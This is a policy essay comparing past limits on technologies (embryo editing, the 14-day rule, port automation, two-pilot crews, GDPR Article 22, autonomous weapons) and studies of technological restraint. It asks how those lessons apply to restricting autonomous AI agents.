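In May 2025, three organisations of scientists and companies that develop gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes the practice as too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. The call has no legal force. Smith and Hunt (2026) add in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* that there is little medical need. Most couples who risk passing on a serious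 inherited disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so they have a good substitute for the refused technology.

Some investors disagree. According to Undark (2026), three American start-ups were considering heritable editing by late 2025. One of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One founder, Cathy Tie, immediately started another company, Origin Genomics. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that Origin Genomics aims to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

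The US Congress blocks these companies by forbidding the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical trials, to consider any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around federal prohibitions, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* from the Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against heritable editing. These laws give some patients access to treatments that regulators have not approved, but they probably would not cover an embryo.

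Another company, Preventive, has raised about $30 million. It has looked at countries where embryo editing might be legal, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Particle.news' *Altman, Mulherin and Armstrong Back $30 Million Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*. Its founder says it is doing laboratory research and is not preparing to start a pregnancy.

None of these companies has announced a birth, and the refusal is still largely intact. But it has become harder to defend on grounds of safety, because researchers who develop gene therapy keep making editing more precise. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and researchers have used it in patients and, for research, in embryos. AI tools pose the same difficulty for people who refuse agents, because a company that makes its model better at drafting also improves the agents that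 others can build from it.

### Fourteen days

Many countries that allow research on human embryos have forbidden scientists to grow them in a laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the rule in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about 14 days, a faint line called the primitive streak appears, which marks the start of the body's formation. Until then, an embryo can still split into twins. British law requires researchers to stop when the streak appears or after 14 days, whichever comes first.

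Warnock's committee could have chosen another stage, but it wanted a limit that was easy to check. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her explanation that "everyone can count up to 14". She added that everyone can keep and examine records.

For a quarter of a century nobody could have broken the rule, because embryos in a dish died after little more than a week. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos developing for 12 to 13 days and destroyed them to stay within the limit. Three supporters of the research called for a review of the rule in a commentary published alongside the results.

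Pressure to extend the 14-day limit has grown steadily since then. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, praised the rule as "a shining example" of science policy while discussing how to replace it. In 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, dropped the fixed limit and recommended reviewing longer experiments case by case. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, later advised the government to extend the limit to 28 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent ethics body, found a strong case for a maximum of 30 days under strict conditions.

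Supporters of extending the 14-day limit on embryo research have good reasons. Many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, when scientists can hardly study embryos. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, says the limit also discourages research that would come close to 14 days without passing it.

British law had still not changed by early December 2026, and scientists have asked for permission instead of breaking the rule. That counts in the rule's favour, but it has been tested only since 2016. Since then, regulators and ethicists have moved from defending 14 days to discussing 28 or 30, roughly as one would expect from Schelling's argument about points on a scale. Advocates of 28 days are aware of the problem and have looked for a new natural boundary. The Niche's *Weekly reads*, by a stem-cell scientist, reports their suggestion that the closing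 of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, would provide one.

### Who can enforce a limit

Professional limits on embryo research depend on several groups, each of which can make forbidden work harder. An experiment that a Columbia University team led by the cell biologist Dieter Egli reported in 2026 shows how far these limits can go. The team used base editing on human embryos not meant for pregnancy. Most of the edited embryos ended up with different genes in different cells, and some stopped developing, depending on how the team delivered the editing machinery.

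In Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the biochemist Alexis Komor said that the experiment was legal, but that a kind of "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities. She thought the team might have broken it and opened the way to editing embryos for enhancement. Egli replied that the harm to some embryos was a reason not to edit without a medical need.

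For three decades, Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Egli's team got its money from a Czech institute, a New York foundation and a genetic testing company, among others. Ethics committees reviewed the work, although the law doesn't require this for research without federal money. Journals usually check the ethics review before they publish a paper, but the team had already posted its results online. Funders, committees and journals can slow down a scientist who wants a normal career, but scientists can get around each of them.

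Peers are no more reliable. Several American scientists had heard about He Jiankui's plans before his announcement. Some advised him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public.

Fertility clinics are a better place to enforce a ban. Somebody who edits an embryo still needs a clinic to produce a child, and a clinic needs trained staff and, in many countries, a licence. In Britain, the HFEA licenses both clinics and embryo research projects and can inspect their records, so a laboratory that kept an embryo for 20 days would risk having to stop all its other work. But a licence applies in only one country, and patients can travel.

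| Enforcer | Power over lasers, germs or embryos | Nearest equivalent for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| States | Cancel weapons, prosecute scientists, license clinics | Laws on particular uses, and supervision of banks and other licensed businesses |
| Funders | Withhold research money | Investors and technology companies, most of which want to sell agents |
| Journals | Refuse papers without ethics approval | Very little, because a company can sell an agent without publishing a paper |
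| Licensing boards | Stop doctors and clinics from practising | No general licence for programmers, but boards for doctors, lawyers and accountants |
| Peers | Criticise, exclude or report colleagues | Engineers who object or resign, without a shared rule against building agents |

Restrictions on AI agents would be harder to enforce than those on embryo research. A scientist who wants to produce an edited child needs many other people's cooperation, while a programmer can build an agent at home with a commercial model. Software engineers also have no general professional norm against building agents, and many regard it as their job.

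Companies that sell the permitted technology also have different interests in AI than in medicine. Companies that develop gene therapy for patients have good reason to oppose heritable editing, because another scandal like He Jiankui's could turn the public against their treatments. Armies could likewise accept a ban on blinding laser weapons that let them keep their laser range-finders. In AI, the same companies sell both tools and agents, so they would lose sales if governments banned agents, unless agents caused so much harm that customers began to distrust the tools as well.

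States can still restrict AI agents through the professions that already need licences. A medical board can discipline a doctor who lets software prescribe drugs without her approval, even if it has no authority over the company that wrote the software. The doctor has years of training and an income to lose, and the board knows whom to question because her signature is on the prescription.

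## Rules that allow assistance and forbid autonomy

Rules already require a person to stay in charge of cranes in American ports, airliners, decisions about loans and jobs, and weapons, much as a prescription requires a doctor's signature. These rules are the closest precedents for refusing AI agents while keeping AI tools, because the people who made them wanted a machine's help but would not let it act on its own.

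### Cranes with operators

In October 2024, 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike. They returned after three days, when employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years. Fortune (2025) reports that the truce depended on settling a dispute over automation by 15 January, because the workers' union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), feared that semi-automated cranes would replace its members. The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline. Schuler (2025) reports in *Done Deal* that members approved the contract with nearly 99% support.

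The *Master Contract* signed by USMX, an employers' alliance, bars "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". On its own, this would be a weak limit, because a terminal where one person watched screens while fifty cranes ran themselves would arguably not be devoid of human interaction. According to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, the longshore union already had this wording in its previous contract. In 2025 it gained guaranteed jobs wherever employers bring in partial automation.

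Those job guarantees make the limit much stricter. The operator of a new yard crane, which stacks containers on land, may sit in an office but must control the movement of cargo to and from ships and trucks. A terminal serving ships and trucks at the same time needs at least one operator for each of these cranes. Sensors and software may help the operator place containers a couple of inches apart. The contract forbids remote operation of the larger cranes that load ships. Employers may keep running their existing yard cranes with their present crews.

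A terminal that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter. If the committee also fails, an arbitrator makes the final decision. The union can therefore delay new equipment and bargain over it, but can't always veto it.

The union can also demand an audit by an outsider whom both sides choose. A terminal that has broken the technology rules must pay $10,000 a day. That equals the pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts at the top wage of $54 an hour, which took effect in October 2026, so a terminal that saved more shifts than that each day could pay the fine and still save money. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, however, the union may withhold labour despite the contract's no-strike clause. This is a far larger penalty than the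 fine, because a terminal without dockworkers earns almost nothing. Even the three-day strike caused backlogs at 36 ports, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025).

The power to strike depends partly on who is president, because the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets a president ask a court to suspend a damaging strike for 80 days. Joe Biden declined to do so in 2024, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side on automation that December. A president who sided with the employers could weaken the threat of a strike.

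The dockworkers' contract expires on 30 September 2030. They have to win its limit on automation again every few years, from employers who will know more each time about what automated ports can do. Austria's ban on nuclear power, by contrast, stays in force unless parliament changes it.

So far, other ports have not had a very strong reason to copy automated ones. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten foreign ones. All twenty had automated some record-keeping or tracking, but only four of the American ports used automated equipment to move containers, compared with nine of the foreign ports. People in the industry told the auditors that automated cranes can stack containers more densely. But two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, had found that their automated equipment was still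 slower than conventional equipment after several years. Some American operators and port authorities thought it could take 10 to 20 years or more to recover the cost, by which time the machines would be wearing out.

Studies mostly agree that automation does not guarantee higher productivity at ports. Tsagkaris and Moschovou (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals*, compared 20 ports in and around the Mediterranean and found that automation alone did not necessarily make a port more efficient. Staff training and the amount of cargo on each ship also mattered. CENIT, a Spanish research centre, found no evidence that full automation raises productivity, though ITF, a federation of transport unions, and a dockers' organisation commissioned the study. A more favourable study published by the Pacific Maritime Association (2022), which represents West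 Coast employers, found that the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had processed containers "at times more than twice as fast" as conventional ones. That comparison covers only some periods, so it does not show whether they were faster overall.

Geography also protects the East Coast dockworkers. Rotterdam is highly automated, but it can't replace an East Coast port for cargo bound for Atlanta. West Coast ports can compete for some of the same cargo, and the Pacific Maritime Association's study recommended automation partly to stop cargo from moving to the East and Gulf coasts. Congestion probably caused much of that shift, but the ports that refused full automation were gaining business at the time.

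The ban on full automation has cost employers especially little. Fully automated container terminals "do not yet exist", according to a study by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, quoted in Freight News. The requirement for one operator per crane is a better test because employers pay for it on every busy shift, but it is less than two years old.

### Two pilots

An American regulation for airlines states that "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots". European rules also require two pilots on passenger jets. Autopilots do most of the flying, and some airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s. The pilots set the route, watch the instruments and take over if something goes wrong. Usually one handles the controls while the other monitors the flight and checks for mistakes.

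Airlines have reduced their crews before. In the 1950s, a long-distance airliner might carry a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced the extra crew one at a time. Pilots' unions fought to keep a third person in the cockpit of new jets, but in 1981 an American presidential task force concluded that a crew of two was safe enough.

Cutting a crew from two to one is a bigger change than cutting it from three to two, because a lone pilot has nobody to notice an error or take over after a heart attack. This makes two a more natural stopping place, in Schelling's terms, than three was, even though the history of shrinking crews could suggest that the two-pilot rule is only a step toward one pilot and then none.

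The main pressure for smaller crews comes from long flights, which carry three or four pilots so that they can take turns resting. Airbus and some airlines have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that some flights could carry two pilots instead of three. Removing pilots altogether would save much more. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated in 2017 that it could be worth about $35 billion a year to the industry. However, in a survey of about 8,000 people for UBS's report, more than half said they would be unlikely to board a plane without a pilot.

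The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of flights with one pilot at the controls during the cruise. The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, reported in 2025 that nobody could yet show such flights to be as safe as those with two. A lone pilot could fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and would have to leave the controls to use the toilet. A colleague who had just woken up might need several minutes to think clearly. EASA paused its plans for new rules and turned to cockpit technology that could help two-pilot crews.

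That technology could eventually reopen the question of whether one pilot is enough. A system that detects when a pilot has fallen ill and lands the aircraft safely would make flights with two pilots safer, but it would also address one of the main objections to flying with only one.

A Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville in February 2024 gives some support to both sides. The first officer lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and for about ten minutes nobody was in control. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady, with 205 people on board, until the captain got back into the locked cockpit and diverted to Madrid. Those ten minutes were uneventful, but nobody could have dealt with an engine fire or a warning of another aircraft nearby.

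The two-pilot rule has advantages that a limit on AI agents would lack. Regulators license every airline and can easily check who was in the cockpit. The rule also costs passengers little. If a second pilot costs an airline $300 an hour and the aircraft carries 150 people, each of them pays $2 an hour. Rival airlines must pay too, so no airline loses customers by obeying. An airline that cut its crews and then had a crash would suffer badly itself, unlike the building firm that dismisses its bookkeeper.

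Even so, having people present does not guarantee that they can take over. Pilots who mostly watch an autopilot get less practice at flying by hand. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew reacted wrongly and lost control of an aircraft they could still have flown, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the American aviation regulator advised airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Similarly, a bookkeeper kept on only to supervise software might be unable to do the accounts without it after a few years.

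### Decisions "based solely" on software

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

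The idea of allowing computers to assist with decisions but not make them alone is older than modern AI. France restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. Lawmakers worried that people would be unable to contest a computer's decision, and that officials would use the computer to avoid responsibility.

The word "solely" is the weak point. A bank can have its software reject a thousand loan applications and pay an employee to click "confirm" on each. Europe's data protection authorities foresaw this and advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant information, so a "token gesture" is not enough. But an applicant who receives a letter with an employee's name at the bottom can't tell whether that employee read the file.

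The EU's Court of Justice closed a loophole in the rule in December 2023. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the lender a score predicting how likely she was to repay. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA answered only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information to the lender, which made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having decided anything, and the lender could claim that a person had made the decision even though it could not explain the score.

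SCHUFA's software only produced a number, which would normally make it a tool, but the court based its ruling on what people did with that number. By the same reasoning, an assistant that only drafts decisions is making them if staff nearly always follow its suggestions. This test is fairer than counting clicks but harder to apply, because someone has to find out how each firm uses its software.

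An Amsterdam case about Uber shows how difficult it can be to establish whether a person or a machine made a decision. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and the drivers argued that a machine had dismissed them. In 2021, a court accepted Uber's explanation that employees had reviewed the cases. In 2023, an appeal court found that some of these reviews were little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew about the drivers or how much they could influence the result, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers first.

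### When review becomes a formality

A rule that requires human review erodes when the review rarely affects the outcome, and this erosion is unusually hard to notice. For example, between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Clerks could overrule the software, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time for each case, and some feared that their supervisors would question a change. The low rate could also mean that the software was nearly always right. But many unemployed people complained about their group, and the government dropped the system after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

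Human review can weaken without anyone intending it. Suppose a lender's software makes one serious mistake in every hundred decisions, and a careful employee reviews 50 decisions a day. She finds a mistake about every other day. Her manager sees that she approves 99% of the decisions, concludes that she could handle more, and gives her 200 a day. With a quarter of the time for each, she misses most of the mistakes and approves nearly everything. The manager takes this as evidence that the software has improved and gives her 400 a day the next year. Every decision still has a human reviewer, and the lender may believe that it is following the rule.

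In this example, a good reviewer approves 99% and an idle one 100%, so approval rates alone can't distinguish them. A better check is to insert deliberate mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to scans of harmless bags. Article 22 doesn't require a similar test, though a regulator could.

The legal scholar Ben Green doubts that better rules for reviewers would be enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable and shifting the blame for its mistakes to the employee overseeing it. Green wants agencies to prove in advance that a system is suitable and that people can actually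 oversee it. That is a sensible demand, but few lenders or employers would welcome it, because effective supervision costs more.

Governments have also loosened these rules openly. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed the default. Companies may now generally let software alone make important decisions if they inform the people affected and let them contest the result and reach a human. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records, are still subject to the stricter approach. The Act also improved the definition of an automated decision, which is now one with "no meaningful human involvement". A person clicking "approve" without thinking should therefore no longer make a decision count as human. Companies also have less reason to pretend that a human decided, because automated decisions are now generally allowed.

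In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. The new text would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Loan applicants could then no longer argue, as they can now, that a bank doesn't need software to refuse them because its staff could read the application.

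Supporters of looser rules point out that human decisions can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, and that an applicant might prefer an answer in ten seconds to one in ten days. An online lender that has to wait for a human reviewer may also lose customers to one that doesn't. These benefits are real and many customers want them, so the temptation to relax the limit on automated decisions is stronger than it has been for the dockworkers' contract or the two-pilot rule. The limit on automated decisions is also the one that has weakened most.

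### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons are systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The United States does not ban them, but a Defense Department directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment in advance, rather than immediately before each shot, by deciding where to send a weapon, what kinds of target it may attack and for how long.

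Under the directive, senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against sudden attacks.

This exemption exists because people are too slow for some kinds of defence. A missile that flies just above the waves may not appear on a ship's radar until it is about 28 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, it arrives in under 30 seconds. If the crew needs ten seconds to recognise and approve each target, it can deal with only two missiles in that time. Navies have therefore used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles since about 1980, and few critics of autonomous weapons object to them.

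Such an exception is harder to keep narrow when rivals also gain from speed in attack. If one army's drones can choose a target in a second and the other's must wait for an operator, the slower army may lose its drones before it can use them. Jamming also pushes armies toward autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides block the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so both have developed software that guides a drone over the last stretch to its target after the connection fails. At first the pilot still picks the target, but a drone that can follow a tank on its own needs only a software change to look for one.

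A state that gave up these weapons would also struggle to check whether its rivals had done the same. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and an army could install the forbidden software on the first day of a war. In the penalty formula, the chance of detection is low and the gain from cheating may be the difference between winning and losing. Governments are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, unless they believe that autonomous weapons also endanger the side that uses them.

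In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The battery's crew had moments to decide. They accepted the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen in the jet. The battery needed human approval to fire at the time, so human review failed too. People who have a few seconds and no independent information can do little more than agree with the machine.

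Human review can also be nominal when decisions are less urgent. In 2024, the magazine +972 reported claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military replied that its systems were merely tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a machine was in effect choosing whom to kill, even though the military called it a tool and a human authorised the attacks.

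Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

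The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol. The delegates agreed instead that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that governments would decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

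The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable, because the experts now have a deadline and a text to produce, but the governments with the most advanced weapons have promised nothing.

The ban on blinding lasers passed under the same consensus rule, but no army depended on those weapons yet, whereas armies already depend on some autonomy and expect to need more.

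Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write a treaty without the major powers, as campaigners against landmines did in 1997. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, because it explodes without anyone deciding to attack the person who steps on it. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and armies destroyed tens of millions of mines. But Russia never joined. Five of its neighbours, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, kept to the treaty for between twelve and twenty-two years, then decided in 2025 to withdraw because they increasingly feared a Russian invasion.

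The major powers have been more willing to promise human control over nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. But a mistaken launch could destroy both countries, and speed matters less for a country whose submarine-based missiles would survive a first attack. Its leaders can take an hour to decide and still strike back, whereas the crew of a ship under missile attack has less than a minute.

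## Comparative studies: which institutional features go with lasting restraint

Governments can keep software out of nuclear launch decisions more easily than out of a ship's defences, but the two cases differ in speed, danger and the number of countries involved. Two cases aren't enough to show which difference matters most, so some researchers have collected many.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gathered about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, abandoned or never built a technology. He described a sample of them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog. Some of these technologies were delayed, for six kinds of reasons.

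| Reason for delay | Maas's example |
|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | Weavers got the flying shuttle in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving |
| Investors misunderstood the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
| Local tastes | American drivers preferred petrol cars to electric ones |
| Government policy | The Tokugawa shoguns banned guns |
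| Political infighting | Rivalries delayed India's nuclear weapons |
| Earlier choices | Funding and hardware favoured other kinds of AI over neural networks |

In other cases, governments planned a technology and then dropped it. The United States gave up several exotic nuclear missiles, partly because of treaties, and a Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

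Maas concludes that restraint is more common than rational self-interest would predict, but he is less hopeful about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions weaker or absent for AI.

His list is a starting point, and he says many cases need much more analysis. Most historians of Japan reject the gun ban as an example. Several of the delays also don't count as restraint, because nobody with the means and an incentive to use the technology decided against it. For example, weavers who had never thought of a flying shuttle couldn't have decided against using one.

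### What three refusals were worth

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at fewer cases in more detail. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* seeks cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (specifically, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet), and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

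| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Voters, protesters and safety regulators |
| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Medical ethics boards |

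AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) roughly estimates that geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year, and that a large country acting alone might come out ahead by around $10 billion a year. That gain is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the benefit to the world, much of which would have gone to people who had no say in the decision.

The estimate for vaccines has a similar problem. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that found challenge trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life, or 720,000 for each month gained. But a drug company would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, because demand wasn't falling quickly.

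Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is therefore unsure whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to question whether the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He also expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. For example, a firm that lets an AI agent pay its invoices keeps the savings, at least until its rivals do the same.

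The figures for nuclear power also depend on what it would replace. In its study of nuclear power, AI Impacts supposes that the United States could move 20% of its electricity from coal to nuclear power and save $20 per megawatt-hour under different regulations. That would save $16 billion a year on 800 million megawatt-hours. Replacing natural gas instead would save close to nothing directly, but would still reduce pollution. Germany's loss is easier to estimate because the country closed working reactors. Closing half of them added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and air pollution caused 1,100 more early deaths a year. The benefits of less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

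### Norms, scientists, accidents and blame

Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of the restraint in these cases, especially where they backed a regulation. If Pfizer had broken the rules by infecting volunteers, it would have risked its standing in medicine and perhaps its existence, a much larger penalty than a fine.

Scientists had particular influence early on. Before 2006, an informal taboo kept geoengineering research to one or two papers a year. Then the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen published an essay about it, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. But AI Impacts counted just two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, and neither went ahead. This kind of refusal can sustain itself, because governments won't use a method that nobody has shown to be safe, and opponents block the experiments that could show that it is safe.

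A single outsider can ignore such a norm. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate, so the norm survived. One company selling capable agents to thousands of firms would do far more damage to a norm against agents.

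Memorable accidents also helped opponents. The Fukushima accident led Germany to close its reactors, although Japan's government has confirmed one death from radiation there. Countries kept building dams even after the worst dam failure killed about 200,000 people. Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement that could use Fukushima, and Korzekwa isn't sure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give opponents a good example.

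Finally, regulators have an incentive to delay, because they get blamed for approving something harmful but rarely for holding up something useful. This incentive is strongest on medical ethics boards, whose members don't share in a drug's profits. According to PharmaVoice, only about 30 challenge trials begin each year, or 2% of trials for infectious diseases. A banking regulator might delay agents for the same reason, since a large fraud is more likely to make the news than the time people lose doing tasks by hand. Korzekwa is uncertain whether AI regulators would have such incentives.

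### Grace's case for slowing down

Katja Grace (2022), who co-founded AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that slowing AI is less radical than it sounds. She uses a wider set of examples of valuable technologies that people seem to have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, fracking and much medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than many people think.

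She also argues that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Countries with very different cultures have adopted similar limits on altering human embryos, even though a country without such limits might gain an advantage. People can reach the same decision separately, or avoid something because others would think badly of them.

Grace doubts that the makers of dangerous AI are in an ordinary arms race. In one of her models, a side loses 1 unit by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side instead loses 10 units. Each side should then build only if the other does, which makes this an assurance game. With the other numbers unchanged, each side should build regardless of what the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and neither should build if it is above 90%.

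Like other race models, this one gives a reason to hold back on AI that could destroy its makers, but not on office software. Her examples are more relevant to ordinary agents, though they mix bans with delays and include weapons that, as she notes, may not have been very useful.

### AI systems that organisations gave up

Organisations sometimes abandon AI systems voluntarily. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for the reasons in a public database of 2,109 incidents and controversies, where they found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI, who described 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organisations should have dropped.

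The two sources gave very different results. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 cases in the database, and organisations had already released 77 of those systems. In the survey, many systems were never released. Technical difficulties were a factor in 14 of its 17 cases, and ethical concerns in only three. The database mostly records public scandals, so it would naturally contain many ethical objections and few projects that quietly ran out of money. Histories of famous national bans probably exaggerate the role of principle in the same way.

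Many apparent refusals were also temporary or partial. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest. Some organisations in the survey stopped building a system because buying one was cheaper or easier. A firm that abandons its own AI agent may likewise buy one from another company.

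### Fifteen limits compared

Seven features come up repeatedly in these studies and in the histories of individual limits. One is a control point, a place where supervising a few parties is enough to bind many. Another is a gatekeeper (a body with authority to approve or refuse a use) that doesn't profit from the technology. In the table below, "low lone gain" means that a single party would gain little by breaking the limit, even if it went unpunished. "At first" means that the limit later lost the feature. The dockworkers' contract on cranes is too recent to include.

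| Limit | Result by late 2026 | Visible line | Control point | Separate gatekeeper | Acceptable substitute | Peers or customers enforce it | Low lone gain | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Tokugawa villages | Held for two centuries | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Amish car ownership | Held | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Kosher phones | Held | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
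| Austrian nuclear power | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Blinding lasers | Held | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Two airline pilots | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Heritable gene editing | Mostly held | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| 14-day embryo rule in Britain | Held | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
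| US supersonic ban | Weakening | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | At first | No |
| EU modified crops | Weakened | At first | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human decisions under Article 22 | Weakened | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Belgian nuclear phase-out | Fell | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first | No | No | Partly |
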